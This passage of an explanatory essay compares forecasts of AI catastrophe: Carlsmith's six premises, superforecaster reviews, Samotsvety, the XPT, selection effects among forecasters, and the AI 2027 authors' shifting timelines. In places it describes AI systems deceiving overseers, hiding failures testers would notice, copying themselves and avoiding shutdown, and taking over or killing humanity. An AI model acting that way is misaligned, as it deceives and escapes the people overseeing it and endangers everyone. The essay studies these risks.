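| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 30% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 30% |

The last two rows differ for the superforecasters because the first of them is a product of medians. That product fell between the two rounds, while the overall answer rose from 0.3% to 1%. The rise could reflect the discussion, the newcomers or the news about AI, and the published figures can't separate these.

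The forecasters' overall estimates also varied widely. In the first round, they ranged from zero to 15%, apart from one person who wrote "20% or around 0%". Five of the 21 gave at least 5%, which was Carlsmith's original figure. Knowledge of AI wasn't associated with higher estimates. The median was 0.15% among the AI experts and about 0.35% among the non-experts who gave a single number.

Some answers support the suspicion that a chain of premises lowers estimates. The superforecaster who gave 15% overall gave answers to the six premises that multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5% overall, but their answers multiply to 0.007%. These two may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or they may have found it hard to assume that every earlier premise was true. But most of the others gave overall answers close to the products of their premise answers, so the format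 can't explain why the typical figure was so low.

### Where the estimates part

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. The two sides nearly agree on the first four combined. Carlsmith's answers imply a 14% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' final medians imply 10%.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about the premise that high-impact failures would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith gave this a 40% chance, eight times the superforecasters' 5%. The superforecasters' answers were lower by a factor of 2.6 on high-impact failures and 2.4 on catastrophe.

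Lifland's answers show the same pattern more strongly. His combined probability for the first three premises is 44%, and the superforecasters' is 42%. Almost all of the difference between his final estimate of 30% and their 0.2% comes from the last three premises. The largest gap is on disempowerment, which he puts at 80% and they put at 5%.

These forecasters mostly disagree about whether people would regain control after AI systems began causing serious harm. Carlsmith sees reasons on both sides. A trillion dollars in damage is roughly equal to six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less serious than losing control of the world, and early failures would warn people while the systems were still weak enough to correct. But he doubts that warnings would be enough. A developer who penalises an AI for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that testers can detect. More capable systems would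 also be better at predicting which attempts people would notice, so visible failures might become rarer without the systems becoming any safer. And the least careful developers might carry on despite the warnings, which would pressure others to keep up.

The last premise, that a future controlled by such AI systems would be bad, is largely an ethical claim, unlike the others. Carlsmith gives this as a further reason not to defer to the superforecasters on it. But replacing their 40% with his 95% only raises the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

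### Samotsvety and the panel compared

Samotsvety published no group answers to the six premises, but two comparisons are possible. The first uses Lifland's recollection that almost all of Samotsvety's forecasters seemed to give disempowerment by 2070 at least a 5% chance. Among the 21 superforecasters, only two gave answers to the first five premises that multiply to 5% or more. Including those who gave an overall answer of at least 5% raises the number to five, or six with the person who wrote "20% or around 0%". Both groups considered the same event, deadline and report.

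The second comparison uses extra questions that Good Judgment asked the superforecasters. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, they gave a median probability of 6% that loss of control over it would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2200. Samotsvety's answer to a similar question was 38%, about six times as high. The two groups were closer on when AGI would arrive. The superforecasters gave a 12% chance that it would arrive by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100, while Samotsvety gave 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100.

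Reading the report closely doesn't by itself lead readers to a high estimate. Twelve other reviewers, including Lifland, answered a similar survey about it, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

The comparison falls short of a real experiment because nobody assigned forecasters to the two groups at random, and Samotsvety had recruited some members through social connections. This selection probably explains part of the gap, but the five Samotsvety members who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining still gave a combined forecast of 23% on the question where the superforecasters gave 6%. The questions were also worded differently, with Good Judgment's limited to loss of control and to the period up to 2200.

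Samotsvety's members had also discussed the report before they answered, whereas the superforecasters began alone. But the superforecasters' final median after discussion was still only 1%. More fundamentally, neither group published forecasts from before its members read the report, so readers can't tell from the figures how much the report changed anyone's forecast.

The superforecasters' reviews didn't move Carlsmith much either. He found most of their written arguments unpersuasive, was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such distant events, and had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He did lower his estimate somewhat, reasoning that their lower figures should reduce his confidence if higher ones would have raised it. He also conceded that good forecasters may be best at judging how much weight each consideration deserves, a skill that wouldn't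 necessarily show in their written arguments.

### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 study of 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants removed some of these problems, because both groups answered the same questions and argued with each other directly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as a follow-up to the XPT. Some readers of the XPT results, including Scott Alexander, had suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments for AI risk.

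The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, and several also had strong public forecasting records. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy and a wider search.

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants wrote forecasts, debated on an online forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. The organisers gave the sceptics extra reading on AI risk and arranged sessions where they could question specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

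The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this more narrowly than usual, as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a rich world wouldn't count.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
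|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

By the end, the most worried sceptic still gave catastrophe a lower probability than the least worried concerned participant did. The two groups' estimates had moved slightly closer, but mostly for reasons other than the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, which suggests they had changed their mind more about the kind of disaster to expect than about how worried to be.

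Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, most summaries matched what the other side would have said. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and people can list arguments without fully understanding them. But the sceptics had put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain their low estimates.

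### Few answers expected by 2030

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and produced forecasts on several dozen, nearly all due to resolve by 2030.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the typical pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, their forecasts of catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart. Knowing the answer would be expected to reduce that gap by roughly 5%, to about 21.5 points. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and their estimate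 of catastrophe would have stayed above 20% whether it happened or not.

Part of this stubbornness follows from the arithmetic of probability. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A forecaster with a low estimate must therefore consider a large rise unlikely, though it can still happen. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can see at most a 10% chance that new evidence will move them to 1% or higher.

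Both groups would have learned a lot if people they trusted had changed their minds. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters as a group would revise their views on AI risk. For the concerned group, the most informative question closing by 2030 was whether respected alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would revise theirs. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 6% if those researchers changed their minds and 32% if they didn't. The median sceptic's estimate would be the same either way. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants most likely relied on peers because a change of mind among them would signal important new information, although conformity could also play a part.

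### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts for a longer period were much closer. They estimated the chance that within 1,000 years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population through misalignment, or push average human wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

This question covers a longer period and more outcomes, and either difference could have narrowed the gap. The groups stayed far apart (1% and 32%) on another event broader than existential catastrophe, the death of more than 60% of humanity by 2100, so the longer period probably explains most of the narrowing.

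The two groups gave similar odds that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They differed far more when the Forecasting Research Institute asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median sceptic said 2450, and the median concerned participant said 2045. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. The sceptics' low estimates of risk this century therefore largely reflect an expectation of slow change, and several sceptics considered even a 1% risk alarmingly high.

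The groups' different dates reflect a disagreement about which outcome needs explaining. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and argued that humanity would die out by 2100 only if many separate things went wrong. The concerned group started from the many large animals that disappeared after humans arrived, and argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics omitted this argument about survival from their list of the other side's best arguments. The argument resembles Lifland's complaint about Carlsmith's premises, so it may be the part of the concerned view that forecasters on the other side find hardest to take in.

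The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter thought this was unavoidable for anyone predicting a break with the past, since the sceptics could point to history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is an "extremely strong signal" that this argument isn't good enough. That is a fair challenge, but it rests only on the good forecasters who stayed unconvinced. Most of Samotsvety's members, whose records are comparable, had studied a similar argument and taken the danger seriously.

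## Who ends up answering questions about AI catastrophe

Most skilled forecasters have never published an estimate of AI risk. Those who did had joined a forecasting team or website, chosen to answer questions about AI and, in the longer studies, stayed until the end. They were also more likely to see arguments that AI is dangerous, because people who find a danger plausible write more about it than people who don't. Any of these selection effects can shift a group's combined estimate, even if every member is equally accurate.

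### A thousand equally good forecasters

Imagine 1,000 forecasters with identical track records. A hundred of them give a 25% chance of AI takeover, and the other 900 give 0.5%. When a website posts a question about takeover, 90% of the worried forecasters answer it, but only 10% of the rest do. The site collects 90 answers of 25% and 90 of 0.5%.

| | All 1,000 | The 180 who answer |
|---|---|---|
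| Share with the high estimate | 10% | 50% |
| Plain average | 3.0% | 12.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8% | 3.9% |

Nobody exaggerated, and checking past scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because the people who answered are exactly as accurate as the people who didn't.

The odds start at 1 worried forecaster to 9 others. Worried forecasters are nine times as likely to answer, so the odds among those who answer are even. This factor of nine can build up over several steps. For example, worried people might be three times as likely to join the site and, once they have joined, three times as likely to open the AI question.

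Real groups can also have similar accuracy and very different views on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions, although the AI specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was eight times the superforecasters'.

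### Joining a team and taking up the question

Eli Lifland acknowledged that recruiting some members through social connections had made Samotsvety "a bit more EA-skewed" than it would otherwise have been. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning, and many of its members prioritize AI risk.

Only five of the 21 superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report put the risk at 5% or more (odds of 5 to 16), compared with almost all of Lifland's teammates at Samotsvety. If "almost all" meant nine or ten people out of eleven, recruitment could explain the whole difference only if worried forecasters were roughly 14 to 32 times as likely as others to end up on the team. A few invitations to friends seem unlikely to have favoured worried people that strongly, especially as Lifland had expected his teammates to be sceptical. But the samples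 are so small that chance could account for part of the difference, and the weeks of group discussion may account for more of it.

Members who skipped the survey matter less. Eleven people answered it when the team's page listed 14 members. If the other three had each said 1%, the combined forecast for takeover would still have been about 13%.

Who chooses to answer a question probably matters more on an open platform, where users can skip questions that bore them. Who joins the site may matter too. In summer 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 30%, while the XPT's superforecasters put it at 9%. Scott Alexander guessed in Astral Codex Ten that the site was especially popular with people already worried about existential risk.

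### Samotsvety's members from outside effective altruism

Lifland anticipated the complaint about in-group bias. Alongside each combined forecast, Samotsvety published another from the five members who had not been highly engaged in EA before joining. Most of the five had hardly engaged with EA, and one shared its outlook but did not take part in the community.

| Question | All eleven | The five |
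|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |

The five were slightly more confident than the whole team that transformative AI would arrive this century, so their lower risk figures reflect a belief that it would be less dangerous. Dividing their takeover forecast by their forecast for transformative AI gives a takeover risk of about 16% once the technology exists, compared with 31% for the whole team.

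Comparing five members with all eleven understates the difference, because the eleven include the five. The published figures and the range of individual answers imply that the other six members' combined forecast for takeover was between 27% and 49%, about two to three and a half times the five's 14%. Within this team, then, earlier involvement in EA was associated with much higher estimates.

However, one person's answer could have changed the 14% substantially. Lifland's method drops the highest and lowest answers, which would leave only three of the five. If those three were 8%, 14% and 23%, for example, they would combine to 14%. If the person who said 8% had said 25% instead, the result would have been 20%.

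By the time the five answered, several had become more involved in EA than when they joined the team, and the team had discussed Carlsmith's report together. If membership raises people's estimates, it could already have raised theirs. Their estimates from before they joined would be much better evidence.

Even so, it is hard to dismiss Samotsvety's concern as a product of EA recruitment alone, because the 14% is still more than six times the 2.13% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for AI catastrophe, though the two figures are for different events. A reader who distrusts the team's links to EA has some reason to use 14% instead of 25%, but would need other reasons to go down to 2%.

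### Who entered the XPT

The XPT's superforecasters had few links to EA. About 9% of them said they had attended an EA meetup, compared with 42% of the experts. Only 11% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 44% of the experts.

The group with more EA involvement gave higher estimates, but its members also differed in profession and knowledge, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of EA. EA can hardly have raised the superforecasters' median, since only about eight of the 89 (9%) were involved in it. Even if those eight gave the highest answers, leaving them out would move the median down by only four places in the ranking.

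In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described how the organisers recruited their experts. They wrote to university departments, companies and think tanks, and asked their own professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which applicants had real expertise. Karger called the result a "convenience sample" and said it didn't represent experts in general.

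He later listed the recruitment among his criticisms of the tournament, telling Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were more closely tied to EA, and perhaps younger, than most people would imagine. He would have preferred to sample from a defined list of perhaps 2,000 people, much as the research group AI Impacts starts with people who have published computer science papers. A defined list reduces one kind of selection, but people can still choose not to reply. Only about 17% of the researchers AI Impacts approached in 2022 answered its survey, and those worried about AI may have been more willing to reply.

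An XPT reader suggested that the experts may also be more open than their colleagues to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Superforecasters already think it normal to spend months on a forecasting tournament, but agreeing to do so is a slightly eccentric choice for a scientist. The suggestion is only a guess, though a personality questionnaire could test it.

General pessimism could have a similar effect. Participants who thought one danger likely tended to think the others likely too, even when the dangers had little in common. If people who see the world as fragile are more eager to join a tournament about its destruction, every estimate in the tournament will be too high to represent wider opinion. Karger, who didn't regard the correlation as a flaw, told Rodriguez and Harris that it could reflect excessive optimism or pessimism, but that the risks might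 also be connected, for instance if progress in AI made biological weapons easier to build.

### Who stayed to the end

Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out of the XPT before it finished, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considered this a big problem for measuring how much debate changed people's minds, because the missing experts might have changed theirs if they had stayed. He was much less worried about the headline estimates, because people made their first forecasts independently and those who stayed barely revised them.

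The sample sizes support Karger. The tournament's median for AI extinction is based on forecasts from 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so it must include most of the 17 or so who left. But his argument only covers people who started the tournament, so it can't correct for the experts who saw the invitation and never applied.

Some participants also lost interest without formally leaving. One said that the superforecasters and experts had been working for months before they could talk to each other, and that the later stages no longer required anyone to post on the forum. Another, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, thought the discussion had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. The discussion also covered 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. Anyone who kept arguing about AI under those conditions probably cared about it more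 than most.

### Which arguments reach forecasters

Sempere, one of Samotsvety's founders, suspected that selection affects the arguments as well as the people. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he explained why he felt uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. His own estimate was around 10%. He pointed out that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing arguments that AI was dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into looking for counterarguments.

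He quoted a teammate who compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so even a fair-minded newcomer will find that the defenders have an answer to most objections. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster below one in a million is unlikely to spend years writing rebuttals. The teammate concluded that people should put less trust in the feeling that their side wins every argument. The teammate didn't infer that the worried side was wrong, since defenders of evolution were right and had built up a similar stock of replies to creationists.

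An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a danger and ten against, and each argument for it doubles the odds while each one against halves them. A reader who starts at 1% will still be at 1% after hearing all twenty, but will end up at 39% after hearing only nine of the arguments for and three of those against. In both cases the reader has reasoned correctly about what they heard. Real arguments overlap, so hearing nine related ones should count for less than this, but a reader who treats them as separate will overestimate the danger in the same way.

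Sempere also suspected that social pressure influenced people's estimates. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often raised their estimates. He thought taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to unusual beliefs, true or false.

The most detailed reply came from a commenter at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for considering the danger very high. The commenter argued that the debate was old enough that it mattered little which arguments were found first. Even if one side works ten times as hard to find arguments, the imbalance matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, and readers can judge the existing arguments for themselves. The commenter also thought that social pressure outside these circles was stronger and pushed the other way, since the idea of AI killing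 everyone sounds absurd to most people.

As evidence of good faith, the commenter cited their own essay listing reasons to worry less. Sempere answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding arguments. He compared the situation to the many medieval proofs of God's existence, which didn't require a conspiracy, and said that nobody was paying a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" to produce the opposite case.

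The commenter then raised a harder problem. If a person who lists many more reasons for doom than for hope is filtering the evidence, and a person who lists equal numbers can't believe in doom, then nothing a worried person writes can count in favour of their view. Sempere replied that he could still learn from experiments, mathematical proofs, very compelling arguments and his own use of AI systems, and would discount only weaker and vaguer arguments. That policy seems reasonable, but it doesn't specify exactly how large the discount should be. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, for example, had already allowed for these worries and still ended up near 5%, so discounting that figure again for the same reason would count the problem twice.

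The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report showed that hearing one side's arguments isn't always enough to worry a good forecaster. Their response fits the teammate's account of people who hear the argument, reject it and move on better than it fits the idea that anyone who spends long enough with the arguments will come to believe them.

The XPT also gave its participants background material on AI extinction that listed seven earlier forecasts or surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%. One reader suspected that this had pulled the experts, whose median was 3%, towards that figure. A participant who had given 22% suspected that the list had instead held forecasts down, because its estimates looked like the extreme position and people didn't want to go above them. The superforecasters saw the same list and ended up at 0.38%, so its influence can't have been overwhelming.

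Worried people may also misjudge how many others agree with them. In the XPT, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. The same people gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for confirming evidence when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in several decades would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and high long-range ones. But that wouldn't explain why the proponents misjudged other people's forecasts, which is easier to understand if they mostly read and talked to one another.

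### Selection towards low estimates

The people who gave low estimates also got their information from filtered sources. McCluskey found that many of his fellow superforecasters regarded recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He could see why someone who relied on headlines would think so, after 75 years in which powerful AI always seemed to be about 30 years away. He admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people held this view, and he wasn't ready to answer them. One colleague doubted that an AI could ever understand causality, but could imagine someone solving the problem after McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work.

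Superforecasters had also earned their title on questions about the next few months, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy. Brier scores penalize forecasters only lightly for taking this strategy too far. If an upheaval has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 2% can expect a score 0.0009 worse than the best possible. One who says 12.5%, which is too high by the same factor of 2.5, can expect a score 0.0056 worse, about six times the penalty. A competition that promotes the top 2% of forecasters will therefore tend to keep more people who underestimate rare upheavals than people who overestimate them.

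This may have affected the superforecasters' views of AI. In 2022 their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million. Alexander noted in July 2023 that a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. One wrong forecast is weak evidence, though, and superforecasters don't always predict that things will stay the same. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report thought it more likely than he did that people would build powerful AI agents by 2070.

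People may also become interested in AI because they think it is dangerous. A forecaster who studies the subject for a month and estimates a 25% risk of catastrophe has a good reason to keep working on it, while one who estimates 0.1% can reasonably return to forecasting elections. Later surveys of people who study AI will then include mostly worried ones, but this selection doesn't make their estimates wrong. If the true risk in the invented example were 25%, the lopsided sample's average of 12.8% would be closer to it than the full group's 3%.

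To find out whether studying AI risk in itself raises forecasters' estimates, organisers could choose proven forecasters at random from a list, record their views before they read anything, and pay them enough that nearly all of them finish. The 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned participants did part of this, and the sceptics' estimates barely moved. But the organisers had picked the sceptics for their scepticism, after a tournament that had already given them months to consider the question.

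## Top forecasters who took up AI forecasting full time

A few proven forecasters have chosen to spend years studying AI. Their careers are a rough substitute for an experiment nobody has run, which would randomly assign such forecasters to study AI. If their risk estimates rose after the move, studying AI may make good forecasters more worried. But people who already feared AI may be the most likely to take such jobs, and their new colleagues may influence their estimates.

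### Where the forecasters went

Eli Lifland is the main example. Samotsvety lists him as first on INFER's all-time ranking as of February 2024, with Nuño Sempere second. According to his MATS profile, Lifland now works on AI scenarios at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. He previously worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant.

INFER's ranking rewards activity as well as accuracy, so Lifland's first place doesn't mean he was the most accurate person on the team. His error on Good Judgment Open was 24% lower than the median user's, while Samotsvety's members averaged 27% lower.

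The table lists others with strong records or reputations. A dash doesn't mean that the person has never published a figure.

| Forecaster | Record | Later work | Risk estimate before the move | Risk estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 1st on INFER, all-time (Feb 2024) | AI Futures Project | 35% for AI takeover by 2100 (Sept 2022) | – |
| Nuño Sempere | 2nd on INFER, all-time (Feb 2024) | Sentinel, which watches for global catastrophes | About 10% for AI doom (2023) | – |
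| Tolga Bilge | Superforecaster; error 35% below the median user's on Good Judgment Open | ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence | – | – |
| Peter Wildeford | Standout results in Scott Alexander's yearly contest | AI policy | – | – |
| Molly Hickman | Top 3 on INFER, all-time (Jan 2024) | Forecasting research, then Metaculus | – | – |
| Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu | – | Epoch AI, then Mechanize | – | – |

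Not one row has both a "before" and an "after", so the table can't show whether anybody's estimate rose.

Some forecasters also moved into fields other than AI. Hickman went into forecasting itself, and FAS's profile *Molly Hickman* describes her as a technical product manager at Metaculus. Two other Samotsvety members with good records, Juan Cambeiro and Gregory Lewis, took up work on preventing biological disasters. Looking only at forecasters who moved into AI leaves out people like these, who may have considered the same arguments and decided that something else mattered more.

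### How Lifland reached 35%

Lifland explained his estimate in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), the book review that led to Samotsvety's survey. The book's author, William MacAskill, had put the chance of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3%. Lifland was 90% confident that this was too low. He took Carlsmith's six premises, moved the deadline from 2070 to 2100, and gave them probabilities of 80%, 85%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%:

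0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 35%

The 80% at the start is for timelines, and the 75% is for the difficulty of alignment.

His case for the later premises starts from the difficulty of controlling something much more capable than oneself. He liked the comparison with a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. He expected that once some misaligned systems were in use, others would follow, because whatever made one hard to align would probably affect the rest. He also thought that only a narrow range of abilities would let an AI do a trillion dollars of damage but not disempower everyone. He saw some hope that weaker AI systems might help researchers align stronger ones, or that an early disaster might frighten people into acting.

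Lifland wrote that further reflection and discussion could move his estimate to anywhere between 10% and 90%. Sempere's estimate was 10%, so the gap between the first- and second-ranked forecasters on INFER was smaller than the range Lifland considered possible for his own estimate.

A list of P(doom) figures that Sizzltek Wiki copied from Wikipedia still gives Lifland's as "c. 35–40%". The figure appears beside his role in AI 2027, which could suggest that it came from that project. It is probably from 2022, when he gave 35% for AI takeover and 35 to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. The same list calls him a "top competitive superforecaster", although Samotsvety doesn't include him among its certified superforecasters.

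In an interview for the podcast AXRP, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, recorded in early 2026, Lifland put the chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50%. He argued that a powerful AI would need few resources to keep people alive, so even a faint concern for them might be enough. Combined with his 35% from 2022, that implies an extinction risk below about 17%. Even that upper limit is about 45 times the median XPT superforecaster's 0.38%, so for Lifland at least, the difference between takeover and extinction explains little of the gap.

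### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

In early 2024 Lifland drafted the first version of what became *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. It is a month-by-month story of how AI could surpass people at everything. In the story, AI systems automate coding, then AI research, and improve themselves until they far exceed human experts by the end of 2027. In one ending, the leading company races on despite warning signs, and misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and aligns its AI.

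Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians can be later because the possible dates extend much further after 2027 than before it.

The next table shows the year by which two of the authors gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of Lifland's earlier dates come from Longterm Wiki, and they match what he told AXRP where the two overlap.

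| When they gave the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | about 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | about 2050 |
| January 2024 | – | about 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | about 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | about 2032 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | about 2033 |
| January 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier |

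The forecasts relied heavily on METR's time horizon measure. An AI's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the coding tasks that the AI completes 50% of the time. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons to the point where AI could replace human programmers, then estimated how long the remaining steps to AGI would take.

The answer depends a lot on the shape of the curve. Lifland argues that growth must eventually be faster than exponential, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. He gave faster-than-exponential growth a 45% probability in the first model and about 90% in a later one. The data can't determine how sharply the curve will bend, so he estimated that partly by asking himself how much harder a 500-year task would be than a 100-year one. His tournament record is little evidence of how good he is at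 that kind of judgement.

A critic who writes as titotal complained that the model had very little empirical support. In a forum reply on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland acknowledged several errors and awarded titotal $500, but defended publishing the best available model even if it was weak. He later added that the corrections might move their median significantly. Both men moved their forecasts to later dates over the following months, as they rebuilt the model.

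Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had advanced faster than they expected. They had thought METR's time horizon was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. Both again moved their forecasts earlier for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using. Kokotajlo's forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

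The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. A company with this kind of AI would do better with no human researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters were responding to METR, which had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. That put AI's contribution about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story.

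This is a large shift for Lifland, who early in the year had given only about a 20% chance that the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, would arrive by the end of 2027. A change in the question may explain a little of the difference. Since the summer of 2026, all the authors have given dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Before that, they hadn't thought much about slowdowns, and some were already assuming there would be none.

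Forecasters should change their forecasts whenever they learn something relevant, but a long run of changes in one direction is suspicious. Up to April 2025, every revision in the table moved Lifland's date earlier, by nearly thirty years in total, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly to AI progress. His revisions since then have gone both ways, as one would expect if he were no longer consistently reacting too slowly.

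### Why an earlier date doesn't mean a higher risk

The date in the November update doesn't by itself show that its authors now think disaster more likely, though they may. In his 2022 calculation, Lifland already gave an 80% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would be possible by 2100. If he had become certain of it and changed nothing else, his takeover estimate would have risen from 35% to 44%. Whether the AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 would not change that result, because both years come before 2100.

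An earlier AGI date does raise the risk in the nearer term. Someone who moves their AGI forecast from 2050 to 2030 should think a takeover by 2040 much more likely. An earlier date also makes the problem more urgent. Lifland wrote in 2022 that shorter timelines greatly increase the importance of work on AI risk compared with other causes.

An earlier date could also raise the probabilities of the later premises, because people would have less time to learn how to align AI and to agree on rules. Lifland seems to take this seriously. He told AXRP that the authors had tried to write a hopeful ending in which alignment took much longer to solve, but couldn't make the necessary international politics believable. If a shorter timeline raised his probability for the alignment premise from 75% to 90%, for example, the 35% would become 42%.

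But faster progress can also make people less worried. In the 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned participants, three of the concerned group lowered their risk estimates because governments and the public had responded to recent advances. The authors' latest dates assume no deliberate slowdown, but an estimate of the total risk has to allow for one.

### A record built on a story

People cite Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, mainly for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021, rather than for a platform ranking like Lifland's. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists what Kokotajlo got right. He foresaw chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents. He also expected the largest AI training run of 2024 to use about 5×10²⁵ calculations, which was about right.

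Such a story is harder to score than a set of probabilities, because it has no Brier score and a reader looking for successes can choose from many sentences. Even so, getting so many technical details right several years ahead is impressive, and most tournament questions cover a much shorter period.

Nardo adds that Kokotajlo's forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI doom by 2070 at 65%, an estimate that depends partly on such forecasts. The superforecasters who read the report disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about whether people would regain control after serious failures, which depends on governments and companies at least as much as on what AI can do. Kokotajlo's record therefore supports his views on the speed of AI progress more than it supports his 65% estimate.

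### Forecasters with longer timelines

Some forecasters who went into AI work came to quite different conclusions. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu forecast on Metaculus, worked at the research group Epoch AI, and then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Besiroglu is the "Tamay" who started the Ragnarök questions. In 2025, when *AI 2027* was drawing wide attention, Erdil argued that AI able to do all remote work was probably decades away.

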